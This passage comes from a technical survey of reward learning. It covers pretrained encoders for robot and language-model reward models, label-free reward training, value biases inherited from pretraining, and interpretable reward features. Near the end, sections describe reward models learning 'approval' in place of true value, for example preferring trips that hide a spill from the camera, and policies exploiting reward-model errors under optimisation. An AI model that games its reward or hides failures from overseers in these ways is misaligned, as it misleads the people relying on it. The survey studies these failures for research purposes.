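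Naming a feature can also resolve ambiguity in demonstrations. If a person moves the cup past the laptop at many different distances, the robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the distance or was concentrating on keeping the cup upright. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot looks for features that vary unusually widely across demonstrations, names them, and asks for new demonstrations with those features in mind. This recovered the reward significantly better than asking about random features.

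All these language methods compute features from a state that already lists objects and their positions. If a robot has only a camera, a language model can still name fullness as a feature, but its code needs an input that contains information about the coffee. The encoder has to extract that information from the image.

### A population encoder without concept questions

Kim and colleagues took the opposite approach and asked no one about concepts. Each of 30 simulated users labelled 50 or 100 segments, and the system fitted one reward head per group of similar users on top of the frozen next-state encoder described earlier. To form the groups, it alternated two steps:

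1. Assign each user to the reward head that best explains their labels.
2. Retrain each head on its own users' labels, giving a small weight to everyone else's.

The small weight keeps a head from overfitting when its group has only a few users.

The table shows how satisfied users were on average with the resulting policies, according to their own simulated preferences. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are averaged over versions with two, three and five groups.

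| Simulated robot | Without the pretrained encoder | With the pretrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 0.784 | 0.798 |
| Ant | 0.417 | 0.468 |
| Hopper | 0.643 | 0.766 |
| Walker | 0.512 | 0.577 |

The encoder helped on all four robots, though only slightly on the cheetah. The full method also worked better for users than learning a separate reward from each person's few labels. But as in the REED experiments, the simulated users valued only aspects of movement, such as stable posture and a regular gait, not features as easy to miss as fullness.

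### How many answers about concepts are enough?

No one has measured how many concept answers an encoder needs after next-state prediction. The table shows which combinations the studies tested.

| Method | Human input about concepts | Label-free pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| SIRL | 1,000 similarity answers from ten people, for two concepts | Autoencoder, in simulation only |
| Browsing | About 1,800 tried options from 25 people | Autoencoder |
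| Feature traces | Ten traces per concept | None |
| Calibrated features | 50 to 100 comparisons per concept | None |
| FLEX | One or two typed corrections in simulation | None |
| Population encoder | None | Next-state prediction |

The two methods that combined human input with pretraining used autoencoders, with mixed results. Bobu and colleagues regard similarity questions as a complement to self-supervised learning but leave open how best to combine them.

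The number of answers needed probably depends on what information the pretrained encoder has kept. If it already records fullness and wall colour separately, a few dozen answers might be enough to show that only fullness matters. If it has lost the information about the coffee, the encoder has to be retrained using the answers, and the JacoRobot results suggest this can take hundreds.

Whether people can teach a concept this way also depends on how often it appears in the questions. Suppose each similarity question shows three randomly chosen trips. If half of all trips carry a full cup, about 75 of 100 questions would include both a full and an empty cup, and so could teach something about fullness. If only 1% of trips end in a spill, about three of the 100 would include a spill. Rare concepts therefore need deliberately chosen questions or a direct demonstration.

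A useful experiment would start with an encoder trained on next-state prediction and train it further on between 0 and 1,000 similarity answers. It would then measure how well a linear probe predicts fullness and how many preference labels are still needed. It should count total human time, since a similarity question requires watching three trips and a preference question requires two.

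## What changes when the encoder is a large pretrained model?

A reward model for a chatbot usually starts from a language model, so it already follows the two-stage recipe. In the first stage, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text by scoring every word on a fixed list. In the second stage, researchers replace the layer that outputs these scores with a head that outputs a single number. The head maps the representation at the end of an answer, typically a few thousand numbers, to a reward. Researchers then train the head, and usually the language model too, on preference labels with the Bradley-Terry model.

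Text also describes people's reactions, which the robot arm's recordings lack. The recordings show coffee spreading over a table, but not the owner's anger or the repair bill. Representing whether the cup was full helps a model predict complaints about ruined laptops. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) cites growing evidence that models trained only on text prediction already have much of the competence people see after later training. The encoder is therefore less likely to leave out information about the coffee. It is harder to know which of its many concepts the labels will pick out.

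### Adding a contrastive task

Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, adapted the contrastive goal-reaching method of Eysenbach and colleagues to text. They treat the text so far as the state and the next word as the action. Their loss is

loss = preference loss − λ · [ln σ(cos(h_i, h_j)) + ln(1 − σ(cos(h_m, h_n)))]

σ is the logistic function. The representations h_i and h_j come from an earlier and a later point in the preferred answer, and training pulls them together. It pushes apart h_m, from the preferred answer, and h_n, from the rejected one.

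On two collections of maths problems, this raised the probability that a correct solution outscored an incorrect one, by about 0.05 on one collection and 0.09 on the other. On comparisons of chatbot answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.5%. A policy trained on the new maths reward solved 1.7 percentage points more problems on average than one trained on an ordinary reward model.

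The representation can also be used to evaluate unfinished work. The team took 50 solutions to each problem and discarded those whose representation pointed away from the average preferred answer. On the harder collection, the most common remaining answer was right 59.6% of the time, compared with 55.6% without discarding any. But the method requires data on which answer people rejected, so it makes fuller use of preference labels and does not replace them.

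### Learning to tell language models apart

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, added a stage between text prediction and preferences. Their method, POLAR, trains a reward model to recognise whether the same language model wrote two answers. For a prompt p, one model writes A₁ and A₂ and another writes B₁:

loss = −ln σ(r(p, A₁, A₂) − r(p, A₁, B₁))

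The reward r scores the second answer by how well it matches the first. The answers came from 184 language models, including 78 snapshots of a single model during its training, and the data totaled 3.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). For the larger of two reward models, this stage took about 160,000 hours of processor time, compared with eight hours for fitting human preferences afterwards.

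All three answers continue the same text, so their topic doesn't help identify which model wrote them, just as wall colour doesn't help when negatives come from the same trip. A model is identifiable partly by its skill and partly by its habits, such as often using a particular phrase or repeating itself. This stage provides no information about which of these traits people care about.

For the second stage, people ranked three answers to each of 150,000 prompts. The best served as the reference, and the reward model learned to score the second-best above the worst. The finished model always needs a reference answer, so when it was used to train chatbots, the references came from strong existing models. The table shows one chatbot's average score over 20 benchmarks after reinforcement learning with different reward models. The chatbot's average before this training was 56.5.

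| Reward model | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labels only | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Labels and reference answers | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Labels, reference answers and POLAR pretraining | 62.6 | 63.2 |

Pretraining added about three points for the smaller model and 2.4 for the larger one. Training the chatbot only to imitate the references left its score at 56.4, so the references alone don't explain the gain.

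Labels were still essential. Before training on any, the smaller model predicted people's choices 66.3% of the time, about the same as a standard measure of text similarity (65.5%). Labels raised this to 74.0%. Even then, the reward partly measured resemblance to the reference answer. For example, on the question of how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", the larger model gave a copy of the reference answer 0.7 and a wrong answer −9.5. A correct answer that first spelled out the word got −6.5, so spelling it out lowered the reward about 70% as much as being wrong did.

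The paper also claims that POLAR needs far fewer labels than a competing model, comparing POLAR's 150,000 examples with the competitor's 40 million. Elsewhere it gives the competitor's training data as 80,000 pairs, so the comparison doesn't establish that POLAR needs fewer.

### Writing answers before judging them

A *generative reward model* keeps the language model's output layer. It reads a prompt and two answers, then outputs "A" or "B", and the probability of each letter serves as the preference. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) first trained such a model to write two answers to each prompt, using 400,000 pairs with the preference labels hidden. They then trained it to choose between answers, treating each label as 90% certain. This resembles Christiano and colleagues' assumption that one human judgment in ten is random.

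On RewardBench, a collection of comparisons unlike the training data, an ordinary reward model with a scoring head reached 74.1% accuracy. A generative model reached 80.0%, or 80.7% with the more cautious labels. Adding the unlabelled stage raised accuracy to 85.1%.

A smaller test shows more directly what unlabelled text contributes. Each reward model in the table learned from 5,000 labelled comparisons of summaries.

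| Unlabelled answers in the first stage | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| 100,000 pairs without summaries | 67.4% |
| 100,000 pairs of many kinds | 71.6% |
| 100,000 pairs of summaries | 74.7% |

Unrelated text helped, but text from the target task helped much more. In another test, GRAM reached 75.6% with 3,000 summary labels, close to the 77.8% of a model trained on 92,000. GRAM had already learned from general-purpose preference labels, so the thirtyfold reduction in summary labels can't be attributed to unlabelled text alone.

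The follow-up, *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2025), has the reward model label new pairs itself. A separate model, trained on 40,500 comparisons with human explanations, writes a reason for each choice. The reward model trains first on a million labelled pairs, then on 500,000 unlabelled pairs in each of three rounds. It scored 85.7% on the RM-Bench benchmark, compared with 79.2% for a generative model trained on the same labelled preferences. The system discards uncertain labels and takes a majority vote over several attempts. These steps catch mistakes that vary between attempts, but not a bias that the model applies every time.

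### Dropping the preference labels

Some systems from 2026 replace human comparisons altogether. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, a program changes one fact in a caption from the web, for example turning a red fence blue. A linear head on a frozen vision-language model learns to score the original above the altered copy. The head for the smallest model has only 2,048 weights. With the largest model, the method beat GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, by 6.6 percentage points on one benchmark. The team used human labels, from another benchmark, only to choose which layer the head should read. In one model, an intermediate layer scored 5.8 points higher than the last layer, which reward models normally use.

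The choice of negatives mattered here too. When the wrong caption came from a different image, the head was right 99% of the time in training but did worse on the benchmark than the untrained model, because it relied on length and style. Two heads trained on different kinds of altered facts tied on the benchmark but differed by 6.4 points in judging which captions contained invented details.

The video reward model in *IsoVRBench* (2026) learned from pairs that the researchers constructed through interventions. It scored 60.1 on one benchmark, compared with 56.3 for a similar model trained on human preferences, but trailed that model by 1.7 to 5.2 points on three others. Scores like these are hard to interpret because, in preference benchmarks, knowing which two systems generated the videos was enough to predict 74% to 78% of the labels. A reward model can therefore score well by recognising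 the generator, which is close to the skill POLAR teaches for text.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) extends label-free training to models that score each step of a solution. Its model was trained without labelled steps or known final answers, and was competitive with models trained on expert annotations. *WildReward* (2026) replaces annotators' labels with the feedback that users give during real conversations. Its models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, did better than conventional ones with 70 billion.

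### Robots borrow a sense of progress

In robotics, pretrained vision models mainly provide a measure of task progress. *TOPReward* (2026) estimates progress from the probabilities that a video-language model assigns to its output tokens, with no further training. It also introduces a benchmark for testing such measures, with 130 real tasks on several kinds of robot arm.

*RoboReward* (2026) instead fine-tunes vision-language models on recordings of robots. Its 8-billion-parameter model was the most accurate of 22 on a benchmark with human-checked labels. More accurate rewards also led to better robot behaviour, in simulation and on real robots. Benchmark results and behaviour agree more closely here than in the caption experiments, perhaps because progress on a stated task is easier to define than a good caption.

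Failures are useful for training but scarce in demonstrations. *Dream2Reward* (2026) describes how an earlier system, ReWiND, creates them by playing recordings backwards. A reversed recording shows the same room and objects as the original, so the model can't use details like wall colour to recognise it as a failure.

In the cup example, though, a progress score would mostly measure whether the cup reached the table, so a careful trip and a risky one past the laptop could earn the same reward. ROBOMETER, another system in that overview, adds preferences between whole trajectories, which can teach the difference.

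### Values that come with the encoder

A large pretrained encoder can supply values as well as concepts. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that reward models trained on the same labels end up with different values when they are built on different pretrained models. They studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

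The team used 54 versions of the question. Half were positive, like this one, and half were negative, such as asking for the worst thing ever. For the positive versions, the Llama models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", higher. For the negative versions, the pattern reversed. Of two models that the same developer trained on the same preferences, the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Llama to variations of "Freedom".

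To rule out other causes, the team trained its own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same settings and the same set of about 77,000 comparisons. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then remained steady. In runs with different amounts of data, mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Even after that many, reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both.

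The difference was already present in the language models. For two models π₁ and π₂, the quantity

ln(π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x))

acts as the reward that would turn the first into the second. The team weighted it by how likely the models were to use each word, so that rare words wouldn't dominate. From Gemma to Llama, "Freedom" came first out of 85,517 tokens and "Love" second to last. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes.

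Both families surely represent both concepts. A likely explanation is that few comparisons of chatbot answers depend on whether love matters more than freedom, so the labels barely constrain that weight and the starting model determines it. Clearance and tilt had the same problem when they always varied together. The tests show that freezing an encoder and fitting a new head doesn't guarantee that all the values come from the labels. They used mostly one-word answers, though, so they don't show how differently chatbots trained on these rewards would behave.

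### Making the concepts readable

Designers could correct such biases more easily if they could see which concepts a reward uses. In a *concept bottleneck*, the model first predicts named qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, and then calculates the reward from those predictions. People have to label the qualities, which is expensive, so *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) selects the labels likely to be most informative. This made learning the concepts more efficient without lowering accuracy on preferences. A concept bottleneck shares a weakness with hand-written features, because it has no separate entry for a quality that nobody named.

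A *sparse autoencoder* looks for concepts without names or labels. It rebuilds a layer's output x from a large dictionary of directions f_i:

loss = ‖x − Σ z_i f_i‖² + λ Σ |z_i|

Here z_i is the strength of feature i, and the second term keeps most of the z_i at zero. This is reconstruction with the added assumption that only a few concepts are active at once. Some assumption like this is necessary, because Locatello and colleagues proved that unlabelled data alone can't identify the concepts.

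*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into a reward model, so that each score can be traced to a few features. *SparseRM* (2025) selects the features that best separate preferred answers from rejected ones. Of its top ten features for truthfulness, four concerned whether statements were correct, including one described as "WRONG, untrue remarks", and another responded to jokes and pranks.

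A plausible description of a feature can still be wrong. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on high- and low-reward solutions and found features that seemed to separate good reasoning from bad but mostly separated complete answers from incomplete ones. A simple method using only which words appear could tell the two groups apart with a score of 0.75 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the cup example, a feature labelled "careful driving" might likewise track whether the trip was finished.

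### Do preferences only have to point?

If a model already learns a concept of what people value by predicting text, preference labels may only need to select that concept. John Wentworth described this hope in his 2020 essay *Alignment by Default*. Seth Herd's *Goals selected from learned knowledge* (2024) develops the related idea of choosing a system's goal from what it has already learned instead of building the goal through rewards.

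Selecting one concept from a list could take very few labels, whereas fitting thousands of weights from scratch takes far more. Picking one concept out of a million requires about 20 bits, or 20 comparisons if every answer is correct and rules out half the remaining candidates. If one answer in ten is wrong, the minimum rises to about 38 comparisons. Both figures assume that the right concept is on the list and that the comparisons distinguish it from similar concepts.

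*Features as Rewards* (2026) gives a small example of pointing. It measures a language model's belief about whether a statement is a hallucination (an invented claim) and uses that belief as the reward. This reduced hallucinations because the model's beliefs matched the facts well enough. But it is easier to check whether a claim is true than whether an action is good for someone, so the result supports the mechanism more than the hope that it will work for values.

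### Approval instead of value

Labels record what people approve of, and a capable model may have a separate concept for that. Suppose in 5% of comparisons, one trip spills coffee where the camera can't see it, and people choose that trip because it looks smoother. The concept "looks good on camera" predicts these choices correctly, while "doesn't spill" predicts the wrong trip.

If each concept makes its predictions with 95% confidence, every such label favours the first concept by ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9. Twenty labels contain one such case on average, so a strong initial leaning towards "doesn't spill" could persist. A thousand labels contain about 50, and their combined advantage of 147 would outweigh almost any initial leaning. More labels therefore make this error worse, unlike random mistakes, which average out.

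One option is to improve the labels, for instance by having someone inspect the table before choosing. Another is to use few labels and rely on the concepts the model already has. A third is to bypass approval and select the concept directly, as *Features as Rewards* does with truth. This third option only works if someone can verify that the chosen concept is the intended one, and the mistaken "good reasoning" features show how easily that check can go wrong.

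### Concepts that differ from ours

Christian and colleagues found that Llama and Gemma rank achievement and relationships differently, even though both learned from enormous amounts of human text. This fits poorly with the idea that prediction leads to a single concept of human values.

A defender can answer that the models share the concepts and differ only in emphasis, as people do. To predict what many different writers will say, a model has to represent many sets of values, and preference labels can then select among them. This is a reasonable reply, but it means the labels must specify whose values count and how to weigh them, which takes more than identifying a single concept called "human values". Narrowing the gap on just two dimensions took about 100,000 comparisons, far more than the 20 or 38 in the idealised calculation. Fewer might be enough if they were chosen to address those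 dimensions directly, but the study didn't test that.

### Optimisation finds the mistakes

A concept that is correct for almost all answers can still fail as a reward, because training searches for high scores. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives its highest score to one answer in 1,000. If a system generates 1,000 random answers and keeps the best-scoring one, it has a 63% chance of keeping a wrongly scored answer, compared with 0.1% if it generates only one.

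Wang and colleagues tested GRAM using a separate reward model's scores to stand in for true quality. With ordinary reward models, quality began to fall once the system chose from more than about 54 answers. With GRAM, it did not fall with up to 244 answers, the most the team tried. Better pretraining can therefore postpone the decline, though reinforcement learning can optimize against a reward model much more strongly than choosing from 244 answers does.

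The usual precaution is to penalise a policy for moving far from the original language model. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) also alternates between training the policy and refitting the reward model on the policy's recent answers. The reward model learns to distinguish human demonstrations from those answers, and if it stayed fixed, it might keep rewarding cues that no longer separate the two. In *Features as Rewards*, the measure of hallucination was as accurate after training when it read the original model as when it read the trained one, so training had not spoiled the measure in that case.

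Because the encoder is frozen, refitting the reward in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* can't separate a harmful answer from a harmless one if the encoder gives both the same features.
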